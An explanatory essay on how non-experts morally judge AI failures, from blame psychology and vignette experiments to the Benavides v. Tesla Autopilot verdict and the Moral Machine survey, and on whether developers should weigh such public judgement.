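# How the public judges AI failures, and whether developers should take account of it

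## What people judge when an AI system fails, and what developers decide

An AI failure occurs when an AI system makes an error, causes harm, or acts in a way its developer or user did not intend. Lay moral evaluation means the moral judgements that people without expertise in AI or ethics make about such failures, or about a use of AI in general. Psychologists have studied these judgements for some years. Whether developers should take any account of them is a separate and disputed question.

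In an invented case, a hospital buys a system that checks chest scans for signs of cancer, and a radiologist signs every report. The system marks one patient's scan as clear. The radiologist looks at the scan, agrees, and sends the patient home. Ten months later the patient has advanced lung cancer, and a second look at the old scan shows a small tumour behind the heart. The company that built the system knew from its own tests that it missed more tumours in that spot than elsewhere, and said so on page 40 of the manual. After buying the system, the hospital had cut the time its radiologists get for each scan.

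People can make several different judgements about this story, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The simplest judgment is about cause. The system's output and the radiologist's agreement both contributed to the delay, and one can say so without blaming anybody. People also judge whether something is bad. According to *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, they first sense this after 300 to 600 milliseconds, and they can sense it about anything, including accidents. Wrongness is a narrower judgment, which people make when someone violates a moral norm on purpose. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" in American English, Malle found only one that referred to an arguably unintentional act. So the missed tumour is bad but hardly wrong, and a reader who calls something in the story wrong is probably thinking of a decision, such as the hospital's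 decision to cut reading time.

Blame is the judgement that someone or something is at fault for a bad outcome, even an accidental one. It applies to an agent, whereas wrongness applies to an act. Punishment adds a penalty. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports a survey of 3,315 US participants, in which those who read about an AI program or a robot said whether punishing it would serve reform, deterrence or retribution. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that an agent's knowledge and intentions carry different weight in judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment.

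Who should pay for the harm is a separate question. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) separated eight meanings of "responsible" in a study of bail decisions. They treat liability as the duty to compensate the people harmed, and point out that the law can put this duty on a party whether or not it is morally responsible. Under the European Union's strict liability rules for AI products released from 9 December 2026, for example, a victim does not have to prove that the maker was negligent.

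The remaining two judgements look forward. Loss of trust is a lower expectation of how the system, or the hospital, will do next time. Acceptability is the judgement that a use of AI may go ahead, which is not the same as being willing to use it oneself. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, surveyed 518 patients at a Dallas clinic. If AI missed a cancer, 58% would hold everyone accountable and 15% the AI's manufacturer. Only 4% were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammogram, but 71% wanted it as a second reader. At least 29% must therefore have given both majority answers, holding everyone to account for a miss while wanting the system to go on reading scans beside a radiologist. (Only 15% of the clinic's screening patients took part, so the exact shares deserve some caution.)

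### The path model of blame

Of all these judgements blame has the most worked-out theory. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, call theirs the path model, because the observer's reasoning forks partway through:

1. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm.
2. The observer looks for an agent, a person or a group, that caused it. If there is none, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
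3. The observer judges whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
4. If the agent did, the observer weighs the agent's reasons. Good reasons leave little blame, and bad ones leave the most.
5. If the agent did not, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it. Without an obligation and a capacity there is no blame.

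People sometimes settle most of these steps at once, as when they hear about a school shooting. But someone who blames in public, unlike someone who is merely angry, has to be able to give grounds. The grounds people offer are mostly the items on this list, such as that whoever is blamed caused the harm, meant it, or could have prevented it.

The psychologist Alicke gives a gloomier account, in which an observer quickly reacts badly to the event and then judges cause and intention to fit that reaction. Malle finds the evidence for this mostly indirect but is not a neutral judge, as an author of the path model. Malle does grant that people have a good deal of leeway when they imagine what someone could have known or done.

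*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the path model directly on AI failures. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in stories of accidental harm involving generative AI. They answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligation and capacity, then divided up the fault. The model was decent at predicting who got more blame. After the researchers ruled out the AI itself as a bearer of fault, the party ranked higher by the model received at least as much fault as the lower one in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But the model was poor at predicting how much blame each party got, since two parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

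In the tumour case, everyone agrees that a hospital should not tell a patient with a visible tumour that the scan is clear. Beyond that, the four parties look quite different.

Step two is hard to apply to the AI system itself. Malle and colleagues hold that people can properly blame an agent only if it can understand norms and change its behaviour in response to them. An AI that reads scans can do neither, so someone applying this standard strictly would consider blaming only the people behind it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) notes philosophers' similar argument that machines lack the moral understanding blame requires, but reports that people blame them anyway. In the mock-jury study, 36% of participants assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

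The radiologist did not mean to miss the tumour and plainly had a duty to find it, so blame depends on capacity, meaning whether a competent reader could have seen it. Hindsight works against the doctor. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once somebody has pointed out the abnormality and lay jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. The doctor may also have had less control than the duty implies. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that they answer for outcomes but have no say in how the AI tools work.

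The hospital did not intend to miss the tumour either, but it did intend to cut reading time. An observer who starts from the missed tumour will treat it as unintentional and consider what the hospital could have foreseen. An observer who starts from the staffing decision will treat that as intentional and consider the hospital's reasons, and will judge saving money differently from clearing a waiting list of sick people.

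The same distinction matters even more for the developer, which deliberately released a product with a known weakness but did not intend the harm. The developer's duty to the patient is also less settled than the doctor's. Some hospitals write such duties down in advance. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's scheme, which makes developers liable for harm from a proven design flaw, insufficient training data, or failure to correct a known error after notification. Clinicians remain responsible for the final decision, and the hospital for training, audit logs and proper deployment. Under those rules, page 40 of the manual would be evidence against the developer because it proves the developer foresaw the risk, but it might also provide some defence because it is a warning.

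### Mind perception

One reason people might blame a scan reader is that they see a little bit of mind in it. Mind perception is how far people see something as able to plan and act (agency) and to feel (experience). These two dimensions come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray and colleagues, 2007), in which volunteers compared characters that included a frog, a baby, God and a sociable robot. They saw God as having much agency and little experience. *Two dimensions of mind perception* (Bower) reports that the volunteers thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and that they most wanted to spare characters high in experience from harm.

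In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI systems low on both agency and experience, placing their agency somewhere between that of inanimate objects and ants. Yet the same people rated a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Something other than perceived mind must be raising the responsibility ratings, or else people mean something less demanding by "responsible" when the agent is a car. Nguyen and colleagues also found at most a weak link between perceived mind and fault. Jurors who saw more agency or more feeling in AI assigned it barely more fault, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. This test was rough because it used jurors' views of the AI systems in their daily lives, not of the system in the story.

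### How vignette experiments work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read short stories that differ in one or a few details and then give their judgements. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, researchers recruited 2,000 US adults to read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from a system called Oncology-AI. They varied whether the system recommended a standard or nonstandard treatment and whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, which made four versions, and each participant read one. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a difference between the groups' average answers comes from the difference between the stories and not from the kind of people who read them.

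Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment very close to the tumour case. Michael Bernstein and colleagues told more than 1,300 people about radiologists who were being sued after missing something. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient if AI wasn't mentioned, half if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters if the AI had caught it. When participants were also told how often the AI's "all clear" is mistaken, support for the patient in the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed fell from a half to a third. In the path model, that fact bears on capacity, because a doctor might reasonably miss a bleed that good software often misses.

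The method is good at finding out which facts affect people's judgments, but much weaker at predicting what people will then do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, say that their vignettes capture what people report and not how they behave, and there is reason to expect the two to differ. In economic games that Malle reviews, about 40% of players said they would punish an unfair player later, but far fewer did so when they could avoid it. Similarly, people who rate a hospital 90 out of 100 for blame may well keep using it.

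Participants also fill in whatever the story leaves out. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* told people that they qualified for a lung scan because of "personal risk factors", and acknowledges that different readers may have imagined quite different ones. These readers were also not the patients who would normally have that scan. If a question does not fit the story, people answer a different one. On Malle's interpretation, people asked how "wrong" an accident was will often rate blame instead.

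The response format also matters. Carro and Lagnado gave each party its own scale from 0 to 100, so a participant could blame everybody fully. Nguyen and colleagues had jurors divide 100% among the parties, so more for the machine meant less for someone else, and the numbers from the two designs are not comparable. Mock-jury studies have one advantage over the rest, in that real jurors also hear about the event second-hand and deliver a verdict on it, though they first hear lengthy evidence and argue with one another.

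### What developers decide

The developer is the organisation that designs an AI system and decides when and how to release it. The deployer, here the hospital, puts the system into use. Between them, they face five decisions to which public judgement might be relevant.

One decision for developers is how low a system's error rate must be before they release it. The usual benchmark is the human baseline, the rate of errors or harm when people do the same task under the same conditions. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) note that demanding perfection harms the patients whose cancers an imperfect system would have caught in the meantime. They also warn that it is hard to prove that a machine does better than people.

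A developer must also choose which kind of error to prefer. A scan reader that flags more scans will miss fewer tumours but send more healthy people for further tests. Fear of blame pushes developers towards flagging more, because missed tumours attract publicity that unneeded biopsies usually don't. A London doctor in *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* expected firms that want no risk to list every possible diagnosis, leaving the doctor to sort them out. Errors can also harm some groups more than others. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. It made as many mistakes about white defendants as about black ones, but its mistakes more often favoured white defendants and harmed black ones.

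A human in the loop is a person who checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. When there is one, both the human and the machine contribute to most harmful errors. How a hospital arranges the check affects who gets the blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read of the scan than after a single read. This finding concerns the doctor's legal risk, and a hospital could act on it without detecting any more tumours.

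After a failure, the developer has to decide what to disclose and to whom, and this affects who gets blamed. In Bernstein's experiment, a published error rate helped the radiologist. An internal test report showing that the company knew of the weak spot would count against the company, because it would make the harm look foreseeable. A developer with more of this kind of evidence therefore risks more blame by disclosing it.

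The last decision is when to withdraw the system, and this is where the different judgements diverge most. Blame concerns what happened to one patient, while the decision to withdraw depends on what would happen to the next thousand and on how many tumours the radiologists would miss without the system.

On the practical view, developers have to heed public judgement because it determines whether people keep using a system. On the moral view, public judgement matters in its own right, so even a company with nothing to fear from the public is obliged to consider it. Defenders of the harm-reduction view answer that lay judgements are often mistaken, and that developers should base their decisions on measured harm where the two conflict.

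## The practical view: public judgement decides whether a system is used

A safe system saves nobody if people refuse to use it. Holders of the practical view conclude that a developer should treat expected public judgement as a design constraint, much like cost. A safe car does not make the roads safer if nobody can afford it or nobody will ride in it. The developer can accept this constraint without thinking the public is right.

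The best-known case for this view concerns self-driving cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015, published in *Science* in 2016) argued in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that carmakers and regulators have to be consistent, avoid public outrage and not put off buyers, and that these aims may conflict. They expected rare but emotionally striking crashes to get wide publicity and to influence people's decisions more than their frequency justifies.

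### The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. In the central case, it can either carry on and hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The researchers call a car utilitarian if its maker has programmed it to minimise deaths, even when that means killing the passenger.

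People approved of utilitarian cars. Of 182 participants in one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how makers should program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. In another survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

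People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others. Another 259 participants imagined themselves in such a car, in some versions with a family member beside them. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In a further survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

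This is a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted to leave it to others. Governments often respond to such dilemmas by making cooperation compulsory, as some do with childhood vaccination. But when Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people about legally requiring the sacrifice, average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every version, including one where a self-driving car would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. The researchers concluded that, by delaying a safer technology, the law could cause more deaths than it prevented.

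The direction of the gap between approving and buying is more believable than its size, because the gap turned up in surveys with different questions. Nobody in the surveys bought a car, the participants were not a representative sample, and the stories left out all uncertainty about who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last. A question about buying also fits a privately owned car better than a robotaxi, whose passengers only choose a ride.

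### The arithmetic of uptake

The practical view comes down to a simple product:

**harm averted = reduction in harm per use × share of use**

The reduction is measured against the human baseline, and the share is the fraction of all driving, or all scans, that the system handles. To illustrate with invented numbers, a system that is 80% safer than people but handles 20% of the driving averts 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the harm, while one that is 60% safer but handles 50% averts 30%. The safer system would have to handle 37.5% of the driving to avert as much harm as the other.

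The same calculation explains why Bonnefon and colleagues worried about regulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a car averts 60% of harm per use, and that a law on sacrificing passengers would raise this only to 61%, because such dilemmas are rare. The law would do more harm than good if it drove away more than about one user in sixty. If use fell in proportion to the survey answers, from 59 to 21, a car that already averted more than 36% of harm would have to avert more than 100% to make up for the loss, which is impossible.

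The formula omits differences between uses. A self-driving car prevents more harm when it replaces a drunk driver than when it replaces a careful one. If a system is more dangerous than people, the reduction is negative and wider use increases harm. The formula's two factors are also not always independent, because the way a company attracts users can change how safely they use the product.

Whether people use a system depends partly on what they compare it with. In a later review, Bonnefon and colleagues report that the median respondent in a representative sample of US drivers claimed to be in the top 25% and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes this puts their own risk at a third of the average. A car with half the average driver's crash rate would therefore seem to them more dangerous than driving themselves, even though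 it would make most people safer. Acceptance surveys can help a developer predict this reluctance, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

### How juries bring public judgement into the law

The judgement of people who are not buyers or passengers also matters to a developer. Public anger has helped to get robotaxis taken off the road. In the United States, people who never chose a product can sue its maker before a jury of ordinary citizens, who decide whether the product was defective, how to divide the fault, and how much the maker should pay.

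Many of these cases turn on one of two tests for a defective design. Florida courts use both, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets them out:

- Under the **consumer expectations test**, a design is defective if the product turns out to be less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, provided that someone was using it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee.
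- Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

Public judgement enters most directly through the consumer expectations test, in which jurors decide what an ordinary person would expect of the product. Under the risk-utility test, they compare the design with an alternative. The two tests can give different results. A car that crashes much less often than human drivers might still fail the consumer expectations test because it brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road, yet pass the risk-utility test because no better design exists. A product with a danger so familiar that it surprises nobody might pass the first test but fail the second because a cheap guard would remove the danger.

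The law also limits what jurors can do with their expectations. In Florida, a claimant needs expert testimony to prove a design defect, and a maker has no duty to build a product that cannot injure anyone. Some accidents fall outside the consumer expectations test. Axelrad (2026), in *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler’s operation*, describes a California case in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Tesla that had its doors open and the key fob inside, and drove it into the child's mother. The appeal court held that the test did not apply.

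### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped a phone and reached down for it.

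According to the court order, the car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. The two sides disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

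The case against McGee was easy to make. McGee admitted to not looking, accepted that watching the road was the driver's job, and could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of owning the car, and often regained the use of Autopilot by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again.

The claimants used some of the same facts against Tesla. The company had recorded this misuse and done little about it. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed. The claimants' experts testified that General Motors already blocked its own system, Super Cruise, outside the roads it was designed for. This testimony is relevant to the risk-utility test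 because it is evidence of an alternative design.

Other evidence concerned consumer expectations. McGee testified that he had believed his car would stop for a parked one. Tesla had told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

Tesla (2025) replied that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee alone had caused it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that ordinary consumers did not expect the missing features in 2019. It also points out that a car programmed to brake for hazards outside its lane may brake for things that are not there and cause a collision with the car behind.

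On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages for the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by the defence law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

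Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains why it mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, were bystanders. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the Tesla drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were not at fault. McGee, the driver, had already settled with them separately.

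So the jury blamed the driver twice as much as the company, and the company still owed about $243 million. For a developer planning around public judgement, it is therefore not enough to know who will get most of the blame. It also has to ask whether jurors will find it at fault at all, and whether they will be angry enough to punish it. (Mock-jury experiments are one way to find out in advance.)

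Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the claimants' lawyers had inflamed the jury with irrelevant evidence about crash data, Elon Musk's statements and other accidents. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida.

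The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's own share of the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

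The Chamber also argues that verdicts like this one will make cars less safe. Jurors tend to judge an old design by what has since become normal, and the claimants demanded the extra features only because the car already had Autopilot. On this argument, Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance. If other makers concluded the same, a smaller share of driving would involve such features, and their benefit would shrink.

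The mechanism is plausible, but the Chamber offers little evidence that makers have reacted this way. The Chamber also assumes that Autopilot made driving safer, whereas the claimants argued that it made drivers complacent. If they were right, leaving Autopilot out might not have made driving any less safe, and better checks on drivers would have made Autopilot safer.

### Managing opinion instead of improving the system

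If the harm a system averts is its safety gain multiplied by its uptake, a company can raise either one. Take the invented system that is 60% safer and has 50% uptake. An advertising campaign that lifts uptake to 60% raises the harm averted from 30% to 36%. To match that through engineering, the company would have to make the system 72% safer. A company that cares only about the total will do whichever is cheaper. Bonnefon and colleagues noted in their original study that carmakers might use advertising and lobbying to influence what consumers want and what governments require.

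A company can also try to change the liability rules. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. A lobbying firm had recently begun to represent Tesla on this kind of liability. Such a law would reduce how much an angry jury could make a developer pay, without changing the car.

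Hiding failures can also keep people using a system. According to Electrek, the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Tesla had earlier denied a cover-up. Whatever Tesla's motives, a developer that cares about public judgement only because it affects use has a reason to hide damaging evidence from the public.

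Settlements raise a similar problem. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes a settlement Tesla reached in September 2026 over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his or her brother. The settlement's terms are confidential, and it spared Tesla a jury trial. According to the report, Tesla has settled pending cases faster since the Florida verdict. This is good evidence that Tesla takes juries seriously, but it does not show that they have changed how it designs its cars.

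The practical view also doesn't settle whether the public is right. In the 2015 surveys, people preferred to buy cars that protect their passengers, though they judged another kind more moral. A carmaker that looks only at use should build the cars people prefer to buy, because disapproval that changes nobody's behaviour does it no harm. Pedestrians fare worst under this approach. They don't buy the car that might hit them, so their judgement matters to the maker only if they can sue, vote or protest loudly enough. A developer relying on public judgement would also get no warning about a dangerous product that people liked.

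People who hold the practical view can accept much of this. Their claim is that public judgement limits a developer's choices, and it can do so even when it is unfair.

They also have a decent answer on advertising, which is that promises are risky in the long run, because a company that raises people's expectations also raises the standard it must meet under the consumer expectations test. In the California case, the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Overselling can also make the product itself more dangerous, if drivers who expect the car to stop for obstacles pay less attention. But the law checks overselling only when a failure comes to light and somebody sues, and a confidential settlement weakens that check further.

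Bonnefon and colleagues expected public opinion to shift as the debate went on. In their review, they ask whether non-experts know enough about algorithms to give an informed opinion, and they propose interactive simulations that would let people see how a system might affect them. This suggests a way to distinguish informing people from managing them. Accurate information about crash rates will raise the uptake of a good system and lower that of a bad one, whereas a clever campaign will raise both. If the campaign works better and nobody finds out, the practical view gives a developer with a good system no reason to prefer information, so the developer needs some other reason to be honest.

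## The moral view: public judgement has authority of its own

Holders of the moral view value people's judgements in themselves, and they give three separate arguments for doing so. The first is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. The second is that shared moral judgements are evidence about what is right. The third is that holding someone responsible is a social practice, so nobody can settle who is responsible without the people who take part in it. Holders of this view can also give a developer a reason to be honest even when nobody would catch a lie, because they think a judgement based on false information is worth much less.

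### People who bear a risk should have a say in it

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) starts with the human in the loop, who can catch a system's mistakes and whom others can hold accountable. Rahwan thinks this works when everyone shares the goal, as with an autopilot landing a plane safely, but works less well for software that steers millions of cars, because the people it affects want different things. If carmakers put passengers first, pedestrians face more danger without having agreed to it.

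Rahwan proposes putting society in the loop as well. In social contract theory, a government's power is legitimate because the people it governs consent to it, and Rahwan wants something similar for algorithms with broad effects. Society would have to agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and on which groups should get a system's benefits and which should bear its burdens. Somebody would then have to check that the system complied with the agreement. Speed limits already work a bit like this. A limit of zero would prevent all crashes, but regulators look for one that society will accept.

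An AI system that reads hospital scans involves the same sort of choice, between missed tumours and unneeded biopsies. Both errors harm patients, and at present the developer mostly decides how to balance them.

Lima and Cha (2021), in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, want philosophers to raise questions, researchers to survey the public on them, and philosophers to revisit their arguments in light of the answers, in repeated rounds. They hold that the people most affected by AI systems must have a say in how companies design and governments regulate them. But they don't trust companies to arrange this, because corporations have incentives to ignore public input and steer regulation, and may adopt superficial measures to look more ethical than they are. A company can also shift blame it deserves onto its AI system. Lima and Cha suggest that universities and public organisations should take the lead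 instead.

The democratic argument is strongest for pedestrians and other bystanders, whom the practical view neglects. But it supports less than its defenders sometimes want. People can have a say in a decision without getting the outcome they prefer. A law that most people dislike, for example, can still be legitimate if they elected the legislators who passed it. The argument also concerns decisions that developers make in advance, such as what error rate to accept, and readers' anger about one missed tumour is not a vote on that rate. A survey gives its respondents no power unless somebody has to act on the results.

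### Shared moral judgements as evidence

Philosophers test moral theories against judgements about particular cases, roughly as scientists test theories against observations. Suppose a theory implies that a rescuer who can save either one person or five should toss a coin, so that everyone has an equal chance. Most people find this absurd. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites an experiment in which 107 of 109 participants chose to save the five. Anyone who defends the coin toss then has to explain why it conflicts with such a widely shared judgement.

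If philosophers' intuitions count as evidence, there seems to be no good reason to exclude everyone else's. Philosophers are a small group with unusual lives, and their intuitions, like other people's, change with the wording. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They think an intuition gives a moral view some support, and more if people in many cultures share it, but none if it turns out to come from prejudice.

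The philosopher Peter Singer rejects this approach. He thinks our judgements about particular cases probably come from abandoned religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups to survive, and that we would do best to forget those judgements. Many examples from history support him. Belief in the inferiority of women, for instance, was once nearly universal, and people overcame it partly by arguing against what seemed obvious. Singer's opponents can reply that those arguments also relied on intuitions, such as the intuition that suffering is bad whoever suffers.

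The comparison with scientific data is limited because surveying more people doesn't reduce a prejudice that all the respondents share. It does reduce random error, since independent errors tend to cancel out, and a survey with 100 times as many respondents has about a tenth of the random error. The size of a survey is therefore little guide to its value as moral evidence, and one also needs some reason to think that people are responding to something that matters morally.

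### Responsibility as a social practice

Lima and Cha describe responsibility as a relation between people, in which a wrongdoer has to answer to whoever holds them responsible. On this account, asking who is responsible for a missed tumour is quite different from asking what caused the error. The patient demands an explanation, and the doctor or the company explains, apologises or pays.

Lima and Cha criticise the philosophical debate about the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly answer for harm done by a machine that learns and acts on its own. They complain that philosophers have tried to settle this without asking the people who might suffer the harm. If philosophers satisfied themselves that nobody was responsible, but patients went on demanding answers from the manufacturer, people would still be holding the manufacturer responsible despite the philosophers' conclusion.

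People can still be wrong when they blame someone, because public blame needs grounds. A patient who blames the wrong hospital, for example, is wrong by their own standards. People's wishes can also conflict. Lima and Cha note that many people want to punish machines even though they accept that the punishment would not work.

I find it hard to get from the relational argument to public authority over verdicts.

 

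The argument is stronger as support for a duty to answer to the people harmed. A developer that hides its crash data from a victim's family breaks that duty even if the family never finds out. But the duty doesn't determine how many errors are too many.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect the public's moral judgements about AI is the website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The site opened in June 2016 and went viral. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, some 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part, making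 39.61 million decisions.

The dilemmas varied nine things: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Because the site mixed these at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each by averaging over the rest. Their measure is a difference between two probabilities:

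**strength of preference = chance of sparing a group with the feature − chance of sparing a group without it**

For youth the result was 0.49. Since one group always died, this means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people crossing legally over jaywalkers and, less strongly, people of high status, fit people and women. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to leave the car on its course.

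The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker. In the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence, the preferences for the young and for women were stronger. Visitors from countries with a strong rule of law were less tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries cared more about status.

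This last pattern makes it harder to use the answers as moral evidence. If people in unequal countries more strongly favour executives over the homeless, they have probably absorbed the preference from their surroundings. Agreement between the clusters, such as on saving more lives, is better evidence.

Some of the results also conflict with expert advice. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by any personal feature, such as age, but it agreed with the public about putting humans before animals.

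### Critics of the Moral Machine

The visitors chose to take part, and most were young, educated men. Awad and colleagues accept that their data should not settle what societies want, but they point out that nearly half a million visitors filled in a survey about themselves, and that no preference reversed between men and women, rich and poor, or religious and non-religious people. This is reassuring about the direction of the preferences, though less so for people who would never visit such a site or fill in its survey.

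The dilemmas also treated everything as certain, including who was a doctor and who would die. No real car has that information. The researchers call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Lima and Cha report a broader complaint that dilemmas are unlike most of the situations in which AI will affect people. A real car's choices are mostly about small risks, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, and it is unclear how a preference about deaths that are sure to happen applies to those choices.

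Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine never let people choose equality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat various groups. Some participants had to pick one group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given the equality option wanted men and women treated equally. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

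The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal that the wording had favoured the equal option. The first two options mentioned killing and the equal option did not, though it could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions but remained high on several, including 92.6% for ignoring gender.

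The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after playing, had used a slider to state each preference, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured the young, but on social status the most common answer was equal treatment. The team concluded that the forced choices had revealed a bias against low-status victims that the visitors would not want cars to act on.

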